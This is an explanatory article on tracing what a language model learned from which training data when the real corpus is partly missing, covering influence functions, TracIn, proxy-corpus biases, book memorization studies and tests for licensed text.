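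How much training data a proxy corpus lacks depends partly on the effort put into assembling it. Adding Nvidia's synthetic releases and Olmo 3's preference data to a web crawl would provide some data from most stages of training. The corpus would still lack the scanned books, the private coding sessions and the raters' choices at closed companies.

### Why token counts are a poor guide to influence

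Suppose a developer did publish the exact mixture. An outsider would then know the share of tokens that each source contributed, but would still not know its share of the influence on a given behavior. The reason follows from how training works. In plain gradient descent, a step on text *z*ₜ moves the weights by −ηₜ∇L(*z*ₜ, θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate and θₜ stands for the weights at that step. To a first approximation, the loss on a query *q* falls by the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. Adding up all the steps gives

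$$
L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T)\;\approx\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\theta_t)
$$

where θ₀ stands for the weights at the start and θ_T for those at the end. A token count treats all the terms in this sum as equal. In reality a step on unrelated text contributes almost nothing and a step on conflicting text contributes a negative amount, while a short run of closely related text can contribute a great deal. Timing matters as well, because later steps can undo what earlier ones taught and the last steps have nothing after them. Real training uses more elaborate update rules, but the same reasoning applies.

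K2-Horizon's largest model, for example, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens and then went through four stages of mid-training. The last stage used 0.2 trillion tokens, just over 1 percent of the total, at a tenth of the peak learning rate. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 78.1 to 84.9, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only from 89.3 to 89.5. This data may have mattered a lot for one ability and hardly at all for the other. The learning rate and document length were the same as in the previous stage, but this was not a controlled test, because nobody trained a copy of the model on different data for the same number of steps.

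A smaller experiment came closer to isolating the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared three short mid-training runs of ten billion tokens each, starting from the same pretrained model. The runs used ordinary web text, question-and-answer versions of the same documents, or a mixture of the two, and all three included the same math data. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, rose from 14 percent to between 43 and 44 percent in every run. Since changing the web text made so little difference, the gain most likely came from the shared math data, which someone who knew only the size of the full corpus would have had no reason to check first.

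Developers often put synthetic data in these late stages. In Solar Open, it makes up about 23 percent of the pretraining tokens overall but reaches 64 percent in the later phases. The last stage of K2-Horizon's mid-training appears to have had an outsized effect on science questions. If Solar Open's late synthetic text also has an outsized effect, a proxy corpus without it would miss more of what shaped the model than the 23 percent figure suggests.

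## What attribution methods return when the true source is missing

A search of a proxy corpus always ranks some document first, even when the true source is missing. Its absence also changes how much credit the top-ranked document receives and what that document's score means.

### A ranking always has a first place

For example, an attribution method might score three documents by how closely each matches a behavior. The real source, which is in a licensed archive, scores 0.9. A public page on the same subject scores 0.6, and an unrelated page scores 0.1. A researcher then divides each score by the total to get each document's share of the credit.

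| Document | Score | Share with the source in the corpus | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed source | 0.9 | 56% | none |
| Public page | 0.6 | 37.5% | 86% |
| Unrelated page | 0.1 | 6% | 14% |

The public page's share more than doubles, although neither the page nor the model has changed. Leaving out a source that deserved a share *a* of the credit multiplies every other share by 1/(1 − *a*), which is about 2.3 here. The distortion grows with the missing source's share, and the multiplier reaches ten for a source that deserved 90 percent of the credit.

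Copies distort the shares further. If the crawl held five copies of the public page, together they would get 75 percent of the credit even with the real source in the corpus, and 97 percent without it. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that many methods score documents one at a time and add up the results. This ignores overlap between documents, so near-duplicates count too heavily.

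A researcher can report raw scores instead of shares. The public page then keeps its 0.6 but ranks first rather than second, and the researcher has to judge whether 0.6 is high. Influence functions have a natural scale, on which a score of 1 means that adding the document to the training set would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues found that values above 0.1 were rare and that none of the eight queries they plotted had a document above 1, even though they were searching the model's own pretraining data. They concluded that these answers drew on many documents, each contributing a little. So a weak top score is normal, and an outsider who gets one from a proxy corpus can't infer that the real source is missing.

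A shared phrase can be enough to produce a high influence score, so a high score doesn't show that the method has found the true source. In one query, an assistant rejects a proposed deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules, partly because it would encourage a race to the bottom. For a model with 810 million weights, a comment about parody containing the phrase "race to the bottom" had an influence of 0.681. For a model with 52 billion weights, a passage about designing the goals of AI agents had an influence of 0.126, though scores from different models are not strictly comparable.

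Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, at least ten million sequences for most of their experiments, and say they probably missed some that were more influential. Because the scanned sequences came from the same pool as the rest, the researchers could fit a curve to the highest scores and estimate how far they needed to search. For most queries, scanning about five million sequences would yield as many highly influential ones as a keyword search of the corpus had found. A proxy corpus, however, leaves out whole kinds of data. Scanning more of a web crawl will not turn up documents from a private archive, and a curve fitted to the crawl's scores cannot be used to estimate the archive's.

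### Credit taken from correlated data

Some studies compare many behaviors instead of tracing one. A researcher might measure how reliably a model recalls each of several hundred facts and relate this to how often each fact appears in a public corpus. In such a study, missing data causes omitted-variable bias.

Let *y* stand for how reliably the model recalls a fact, *p* for the fact's presence in public text and *a* for its presence in absent data. Rescale *p* and *a* so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one. Suppose that the true relationship is

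$$
y = 0.1\,p + 0.9\,a
$$

so the absent data does nearly all the work. Suppose also that *p* and *a* have a correlation of 0.8, because facts that are common in licensed books tend to be common on the web. The researcher can see only *p*. A straight-line fit of *y* on *p* has the slope

$$
\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)} = 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.82
$$

The fit overstates the effect of public text by a factor of about eight. The extra 0.72 comes from the missing data, whose effect the fit assigns to public text because the two are correlated.

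The fit would also look good, with public text alone accounting for about 70 percent of the variation in recall. If the researcher could include the absent data, public text would explain less than half a percentage point more than the absent data alone. Testing more facts would only make the incorrect estimate of 0.82 more precise. The error disappears if the two kinds of data are uncorrelated. If the correlation is −0.8, the slope becomes −0.62, and public text seems to make recall worse.

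A proxy study can predict a model's behavior well and still be wrong about its cause. Here, 0.82 is the right number for predicting how well the model will recall another fact from the same mixture, given only that fact's count on the web. But it overstates the effect of removing the public text, which would lower recall by only 0.1 for each unit of *p*.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested how well Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, predicted a text depending on how much similar text the model's training corpus contained. When they measured similarity using only the 1,000 nearest training passages, texts with more similar text in the corpus were slightly easier to predict. When they used a random sample of passages, the relationship reversed. Missing data did not cause the reversal, because they had the real corpus, but it shows how much such a correlation depends on which passages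 researchers count.

The fine-tuning experiment with paraphrased exam questions avoids this problem because the researchers chose the questions at random. The added paraphrases therefore had no systematic link to anything else the model might have learned from, so the gain in accuracy measures their effect. An outsider studying a finished model can't randomize what went into its original training data.

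### Scoring a document the model never trained on

Influence functions score each document separately, so the slope of 0.82 doesn't apply to them directly. As noted earlier, the score for a document outside the training set estimates the effect that adding it would have, not an effect it had. Grosse and colleagues point out that the formula treats adding and removing a document as having equal and opposite effects, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the model trained on the document.

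*Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) uses the forward-looking estimate to score data that a developer has not yet trained on and decide what to acquire next.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) present a method called TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It multiplies the gradients of a document and a query at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They consider it valid to apply TracIn to a document outside the training set, as an estimate of the influence the document would have had if the model had trained on it at those checkpoints. They add that such a document had no effect on training or on the checkpoints.

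The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a model learned a software command so well from a private manual that it now predicts any text about the command almost perfectly. A public tutorial on the command then has a small gradient, because the model has little left to learn from it, so the estimated effect of adding the tutorial is small. If the developer had trained the model on the tutorial instead of the manual, the tutorial's effect could have been large. The absent source lowers the public text's score here, whereas it raised the shares in the first example.

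Text that the model predicts badly has large gradients and can score highly for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues found this with training examples that their model misclassified, and filtered them out of the results to see a clearer pattern. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, divides each score by the size of the training sentence's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale their gradients. Rescaling keeps unusual text from dominating the ranking, but it discards information about how much the document would change the model. The rescaled score mostly measures whether the document and the query would change the weights in similar directions.

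Missing data also affects the Hessian, the table of curvatures in the influence formula. The formula uses the average curvature over the real training data, which an outsider has to estimate from the proxy. Suppose half the training data is public and half is absent, and that along one direction in which the weights can move, the loss has a curvature of 1 on the public half and 9 on the absent half. The true average is 5, but the proxy gives 1. Since the formula divides by the curvature, a document whose gradient lies along this direction gets a score five times too high. The absent data is likely to produce high curvature in the directions that matter for its own subject, so the documents with inflated scores may well be the ones that resemble it. Grosse and colleagues add a constant, called damping, to the curvature, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

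Comparing gradients directly avoids the Hessian but is less accurate. Sindlinger and colleagues found that it consistently performed worst of the three methods they tested. When Grosse and colleagues tried it on an 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked documents had no noticeable relationship to the query.

Part of what these scores measure doesn't depend on what a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues found that even untrained networks could give informative attribution scores, though they were ranking documents from a training set they knew in full. Their result suggests that a gradient score partly reflects how similar two texts are as the network processes them. A public document can have this similarity to a missing source.

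### The part left unexplained

Influence functions don't measure how much of a behavior the public documents leave unexplained. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training documents add up to zero, and so do their influence scores on any query. That leaves no usable total from which to subtract the public documents' share. Grosse and colleagues get around this by discarding the negative scores. By this measure, which they call very crude, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence in a model with 22 billion weights, depending on the query.

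TracIn, in its idealized form, does have a total. Garima and colleagues imagine training on one document at a time and recording the loss on the query before and after every step. A document's influence is the sum of the reductions in loss at the steps that used it:

$$
\operatorname{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\bigl[L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\bigr]
$$

where *z*ₜ stands for the document used at step *t*. Adding up the influences of all the documents gives the sum over training steps from the discussion of token counts, but without the approximation. Every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so only the first and last losses remain:

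$$
\sum_{z}\operatorname{TracIn}(z,q)=L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T)
$$

If the loss on the query fell from 10 to 2 during training, the influences of all the training documents add up to 8. If the public documents accounted for 5, the other 3 would come from missing data. This remainder would be ideal for a proxy study, since it would measure how much the corpus lacked for the behavior under study.

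An outsider can estimate the total drop in loss. The final loss can be measured from the released weights, and the initial loss is easy to approximate because an untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the initial loss is about 10.8 per token. But the outsider can't calculate how much of the drop came from the public documents. That requires the weights at every step that used a public document and a record of which steps those were, and developers of open-weight models often release only the finished model or a base and an instruct version. Scoring the proxy corpus at the released weights is not a substitute, because the scores describe updates that may never have happened. They could add up to 3 or to 300, so subtracting them from the total of 8 wouldn't show how much of the drop came from the missing documents.

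Even developers can only approximate the sum, because real training processes many documents in each step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. Garima and colleagues found no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the documents in a batch, so they divide a first-order estimate of it. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change at each step.

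For longer training runs, Garima and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint mattered in the original experiments. With the digit network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the final one did, since gradients shrink as the loss levels off. In an image classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one emphasized trucks. Garima and colleagues caution that using only the final model could give noisy results, and outsiders usually have no other checkpoint.

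Garima and colleagues advise users to inspect enough influential examples to account for the loss on the query. Someone with the training set and its checkpoints can use this as a rough rule for when to stop looking. A researcher with a proxy corpus might read every document in it without accounting for the loss, and would have no way to tell that this had happened.

### How often rankings find a source that is there

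Sindlinger and colleagues, who compared models trained with and without chosen sentences, also reported how often a ranking finds the true source when the corpus contains it. They trained small GPT-2 models, one on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested the models on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three sentence templates for that fact.

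The researchers kept only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training corpus, which left 601 facts for the openly licensed text and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one, unless that entity was very common. They then tested the rankings on the facts that only the unfiltered model knew.

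For these facts, they ranked the removed sentences together with five million others. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences for the openly licensed corpus named both entities, and at most 26 percent did for Wikipedia. These figures come from a favorable setting, in which the method compares each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one.

Among the other sentences in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, about 66 percent named only one of the two entities, and 19 percent named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical sentence would mention Paris but not France. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on the rescaling of gradients, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

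The experiments did not test what happens when the true source was used in training but is missing from the search, though part of the answer follows from how the scores work. As long as the estimate of the Hessian stays the same, a sentence's score doesn't depend on which other sentences are in the pool. Deleting the sentences that state the fact would therefore leave the rest in the same order, and similar sentences from lower in the ranking would move up to fill the gaps. Most of the top ten would stay the same, and an outsider would find the list about as convincing as the one from the complete corpus.

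The methods were better at finding grammatical patterns. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten results contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30 percent for the largest model, although many of the other results were relevant, such as sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". A simpler method, plain keyword ranking, found the reflexive pronouns every time.

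Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models had at most about 356 million weights. Larger models may not do much better on facts. The researchers cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

### Whether related text teaches the same thing

If a sentence about Paris helped the model learn that Paris is the capital of France, crediting that sentence is partly correct. Training the filtered models without the sentences that stated the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for the openly licensed corpus (from 18.8 to 15.1 percent) and 3.2 points for Wikipedia (from 20.5 to 17.3 percent). This suggests that a model can learn much the same thing from related text, and that public text could partly substitute for a missing source.

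The small drop in accuracy understates how much the models changed. The first model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts, and the filtered model lost 52 of them. For Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of about 660. Between 40 and 46 percent of the learned facts disappeared, and overall accuracy held up only because the filtered models correctly answered other questions that the originals had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format explains these gains. With "Warsaw" removed from the training data, for example, a model may be less likely to choose it over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

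More than half of the learned facts survived the filtering. Chance can't explain this, since random guessing would get about one fact in a thousand right. The model may have learned them from related text. But the filters may also have missed sentences that referred to an entity by an unusual name, or the model may have learned which answers are generally likely. The evidence for substitution is therefore real but weaker than a drop of under four points suggests.

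Direct evidence seems harder to replace for some kinds of grammar than for others. In the largest models, filtering lowered accuracy by 32 points on words such as "anymore" that normally require a negation, and by 25 points on reflexive pronouns. It lowered accuracy by only 7 points on sentences like "There are few cars," though the filters may have missed some examples here too.

According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* covers 15 grammatical patterns and examines influential sentences that do not contain the pattern being tested. Removing the most influential of these reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. This suggests that some lookalikes do contribute to what a model learns. But the study removed sentences from the training data, so it doesn't show that a lookalike from another corpus contributed anything.

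### What a working substitute proves

Morris and colleagues tested how well public text can replace the real data. They applied their method, SELECT, to the news classifier described earlier, two other classifiers, and a language model they had fine-tuned to predict general text.

| Test | Random public text | Text chosen by SELECT | Real data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
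| Encyclopedia categories, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Text prediction, perplexity | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 78% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of the gap SELECT closed between random text and the real data. SELECT did best at text prediction and on the news classifier, and much worse on the other two.

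In the classification tests, the fine-tuned model labeled the public passages, so what it had learned about news topics reached the new model through those labels. Training on randomly chosen passages with these labels gave 65.6 percent accuracy on a four-class task, where guessing would give about 25 percent. Careful selection added another 14 points, so most of the improvement over guessing didn't depend on finding the right passages.

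The text-prediction test shows more clearly that a text can be useful without resembling the original. Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen texts were from the real data in meaning by calculating how much one collection of text representations would have to shift to match the other. For the model with three billion weights, the distance was 1.329 for text chosen by SELECT and 1.331 for random text, and the overlap in vocabulary was also nearly the same. Morris and colleagues explain that the public collection was already very similar to the real data, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the choice of texts lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, and neither similarity measure showed this difference.

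Picking the public texts with the highest likelihood, a much simpler rule, sometimes worked nearly as well as SELECT. For the model with one billion weights, it gave a perplexity of 2.63, against 2.61 for SELECT. Texts may be good for training because they are typical or easy to predict, so their usefulness is weak evidence that the developer used them.

Morris and colleagues tried choosing the passages with the highest individual scores, much as a proxy study does when it reports its top results. The news classifier's accuracy was 48 percent with these passages, compared with 65.6 percent with random ones. They think the top passages were too similar to one another, a weakness that Tailor and colleagues also identify in rankings that score documents separately. SELECT avoids this by judging each new passage together with those already chosen. A list of top matches may therefore be a poor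 sample of the text needed to reproduce a behavior, even when the corpus contains a good substitute.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of public corpus. For the news classifier, it ranged from 36 percent with short film reviews to 79 percent with Wikipedia passages. Newsgroup posts gave 70 percent, although they seem closer to news stories than encyclopedia passages do. SELECT returned a set of passages from every corpus, including those that worked badly. Morris and colleagues could tell the good sets from the bad because they trained a new model on each and tested it, which a study that only ranks passages does not do.

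As the share of real fine-tuning data mixed into the public collection grew from 10 to 90 percent, both the accuracy and the similarity to the real data improved. SELECT can thus use the true source when it is available. This is little help to an outsider, because a good result could mean that the collection contains either the true source or an effective substitute.

A working substitute proves that the original data was not the only possible source of the behavior. Public text was enough to produce most of it, starting from those weights and, in the classification tests, using the model's own labels. Removing one dataset may therefore not prevent a behavior, since the model might learn the same thing from what is left. But a working substitute doesn't establish which text the model learned from. The news classifier's behavior could be largely reproduced with Wikipedia passages, at 79 percent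 accuracy, or with general web passages, at 74 percent, although the original model had been fine-tuned on neither.

The failure of a substitute collection also doesn't show that the behavior required private data. Film reviews gave poor results for a news classifier, either because they lacked the right material or because SELECT failed to find it, but another public collection worked well.

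## Licensed books, news and proprietary code

Licensed books probably have more public substitutes than any other missing data, because readers quote, review, summarize and copy them online. How well these substitutes replace the book depends on the behavior being traced. A model can learn a novel's plot from a fan page and its exact wording from a pirated copy, but it may need much more of the author's work to write convincingly in that author's style. The public rarely reads private code, so a search for substitutes will find much less.

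### What a search returns for one novel

*The Hunger Games*, a 2008 novel by Suzanne Collins, is still in copyright. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three production models on another author's books, and all three could then reproduce long passages of Collins's novel. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, verbatim passages of more than 50 words covered 43.6 percent of the novel, and the longest was 467 words. The fine-tuning data did not include the novel, so the models must have learned these passages earlier.

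For each of 81 books, the researchers took the 50 longest passages that the models had recalled and searched for them in two corpora derived from Common Crawl. One, with 3.71 trillion tokens, was used to train OLMo 2, and the other, with 4.51 trillion, was used to train Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 corpus contained a long stretch of *The Hunger Games* that included, word for word, a passage in which the heroine searches a bakery's trash for food. The OLMo 2 corpus contained another passage from the novel, a conversation about having children, taken from a website that hosts the novel's text. An exact search missed this passage because the punctuation differed slightly.

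A proxy corpus can therefore contain a copy of the novel from a public website, even if the developer trained on a licensed edition. Tracing a famous line would probably lead to quotation sites, and tracing a plot summary would lead to reviews, study guides and fan pages. Crediting a fan page for a plot summary may even be correct, since a model could easily have learned the plot there.

How much book text seems to be missing from the crawls depends on how strictly the search compares punctuation and capital letters.

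| Recalled passages absent from both corpora | Exact match | Ignoring case and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the 81 books | 61% | 26% |
| Passages longer than 150 words | about 90% | about 13% |

Even the lower figures are probably too high. For example, both searches missed a passage from Veronica Roth's novel *Divergent* that was in the Olmo 3 corpus. The passage was on a page cataloguing the book, where extra metadata and formatting broke up the text.

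Liu and colleagues argue that models that had seen only scattered excerpts online should not be able to reproduce hundreds of words in a row. They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. But their examples show that web crawls also contain long continuous stretches of these novels. And since nearly every book was in a pirated collection, they could not compare recall for books inside and outside those collections. The models may well have trained on pirated books, but the searches don't rule out that they learned the text from copies on ordinary websites.

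### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured recall for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For a 100-token passage *z*, this is

$$
p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})
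$$

where *z*ₜ stands for the token at position *t*. Multiplying 50 probabilities gives a small number unless the model is confident at nearly every step. If it gave each correct token a 90 percent chance, the whole continuation would have a chance of only about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

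To check that a model could not pass this test by guessing, researchers tried Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations scored below the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion.

Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of each of two novels is in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

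| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | Same novel, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

A model can train on a whole novel and still reproduce almost none of it, so low recall doesn't show that a book was missing from the training data. Recall may also be low because the prompt was short. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 percent when given 800.

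Production models vary just as widely in how much of a book can be extracted from them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0 and 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* novel from four models, but 10 percent or less in most of their experiments on other books.

Post-training can hide what a model has memorized. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a book's words that they could recover from versions of Llama 3.1 405B in matching runs of five or more words. This share reached 92.0 percent for the base model, fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent for the instruct model, depending on the book, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after further fine-tuning. Runs of five words can include common phrases, so these figures overstate how much distinctive prose each version recalled, but this cannot explain such a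 large fall and recovery. The instruct model seldom produced the book's text even though it was still in the weights. A search of a pretraining corpus might correctly identify where the model learned the text, but could not explain why the instruct model rarely repeats it.

### Whether recall follows public copies

If models recall the passages that appear most often on the web, a proxy corpus should be a good guide to what they remember. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.704 between how much of a book the models recalled and its number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. They take this to confirm that exposure on the internet contributes to memorization.

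But the number of ratings measures a book's popularity, not how many copies of its text are online. Readers quote popular books more often, and popular books may appear in more pirated collections and more editions. Recall that the complete books produced may therefore be attributed to the web copies, as with the correlated sources discussed earlier.

Comparing passages within one book avoids part of this problem because the book's popularity is constant. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that the researchers confirmed are widely duplicated online. A complete copy of the novel contains each passage only once, so it can't easily explain why the models memorized these two in particular. Extra copies on the web are a likely reason, although memorable wording could also make a passage easier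 to learn.

The same study tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books. With prompts of up to 800 tokens, it could reproduce text in only four small areas of the book, all containing widely duplicated quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on the book, had memorized most of it.

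Phi 4 therefore learned this book's quotations from the public text in its training data, but not the rest of the book. The comparison with Llama is imperfect because the two models also differ in size and training recipe, and nobody trained a copy of Phi 4 with the book added. The result may not apply to books like *The Hunger Games*, whose text was on crawled websites, because a model may be able to learn long passages of them from a web crawl alone.

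The number of public copies also can't explain all the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size managed 3.9 and 5.8 percent, perhaps because they hadn't trained on the complete novel. But the two Llama models in the table both trained on Books3 and still differed greatly in how much of *Harry Potter* they recalled. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices.

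The three production models in the *Hunger Games* study, by contrast, agreed closely. The amounts they recalled of each book had a correlation of at least 0.90 for every pair, and the models tended to recall the same words. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the developers used much of the same data. The agreement could come from a shared web crawl, which would help a proxy corpus, or from a shared pirated library missing from the proxy, which would not.

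### Tests for books and paywalled news

A researcher who has a licensed or paywalled text can test the model on it without a proxy corpus. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, hid words that were hard to guess from context, such as the name of a minor character, and asked the model to fill them in. They classified a passage as memorized if the model recovered at least two hidden words.

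They tried this on 8,000 excerpts, about half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the tested models' training data ended. With character names hidden, they flagged 75 percent of the popular-book excerpts for GPT-4, and 82 percent of all the excerpts they flagged came from those books. For GPT-3.5, a similar share of the flagged excerpts came from popular books, but they flagged only 47 percent of the popular-book excerpts.

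The popular books are also older and much more widely discussed than the other group, so a model could have learned some of the characters' names from reviews and fan pages. The researchers tried to avoid easy guesses by hiding words to which a smaller model assigned low probability. But a small model may fail to predict a character's name in a famous novel, while GPT-4 could predict it without having trained on the passage. The test therefore can't fully distinguish training on a book from training on public text about it.

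The approach worked less well on news. The test used 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and, for comparison, 100 CNN articles published after the models' cutoff. For GPT-4, the version with the highest recall flagged 44 of the *Times* articles. About 65 percent of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 24 CNN articles that the model could not have seen. A stricter version's flags were correct 70 percent of the time, but it flagged only 14 of the *Times* articles. For GPT-3.5, the approach did at best slightly better than chance. The *Times* had submitted these articles as evidence because GPT-4 had allegedly memorized them, so typical articles would probably be harder to detect.

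These figures also depend on an even mix of seen and unseen articles. If an auditor applied the first version of the test to 1,000 articles, 100 of which a model had trained on, the same error rates would produce 44 correct flags and 216 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the flags would be right. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing tests usually judge each text separately, without controlling the share of identifications that are wrong. Its method compares each candidate with texts the model is known not to have seen, then sets the cutoff to limit that share. For this to work on a licensed archive, the unseen texts have to be comparable to the candidates. Novels from 2023 are a poor comparison for older bestsellers, as are CNN articles for the *Times*.

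Even a trace that correctly identifies a news article can't show whether the article came from a publisher's archive or from a copy in a web crawl. A model could also learn the facts of a story without training on the article, because other outlets report the same events. Public text is therefore a better substitute for the facts in licensed news than for its wording.

### Adding an author's complete works

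Changing the training data and measuring the result is more direct than searching for a source. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did this for literary style. The researchers asked graduates of leading American creative writing programs and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. In one condition, the models received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

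Then 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. For trained readers judging style, the odds ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16, which means they chose the AI passage 74 percent of the time, or about 2.8 times as often as the human one, not eight times. The ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's odds, which squares the 2.8. The figures for prompting in the table below follow from the published odds ratios in the same way.

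| Readers and question | AI passage preferred, prompting only | AI passage preferred, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning on an author's complete works clearly changed how the model wrote. An AI detector identified 97 percent of the passages from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Results were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on. The published costs imply roughly 1 million to 11 million tokens of paid training per author, which is small compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

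GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model in this study, had probably trained on some of the same authors before fine-tuning, so the results don't show that a model needs licensed books to write well in an author's style. The later *Hunger Games* study found that GPT-4o could reproduce passages of 425 words from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and 103 words from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, and both authors were among the 50. In such cases, fine-tuning may have added little new text and mainly made the model write consistently in one author's style instead of its usual one.

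The experiment therefore shows that concentrated training on an author's books has a large effect, but not how much the model would have lost if the books had never been in its pretraining data. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure that loss, which would require a developer to train two models from scratch, one with the books and one without. They also did not test whether public text is an adequate substitute, which researchers could do by fine-tuning another copy of the model on an equal amount of quotations, reviews and fan fiction.

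### The dispute over the em dash

Some models use the em dash so often that many readers treat it as a sign of machine-written text. People disagree about the cause. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the habit to markdown, a simple text-formatting system common on GitHub and other technical websites, which uses hyphens for list items and dividing lines. Freeburg proposes that models learn from this to treat dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that they keep using dashes in ordinary prose because a dash is also normal punctuation.

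A second explanation, which Freeburg credits to Sean Goedecke, is that the dashes come from digitized nineteenth-century books, written when writers used more em dashes. A third is that human raters liked prose with dashes because it sounded educated, so post-training made dashes more common. Freeburg considers the three explanations compatible.

In the study's main experiment, twelve instruct models wrote essays on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to use plain prose without markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold text, but its effect on dashes varied widely.

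| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no restrictions | With markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
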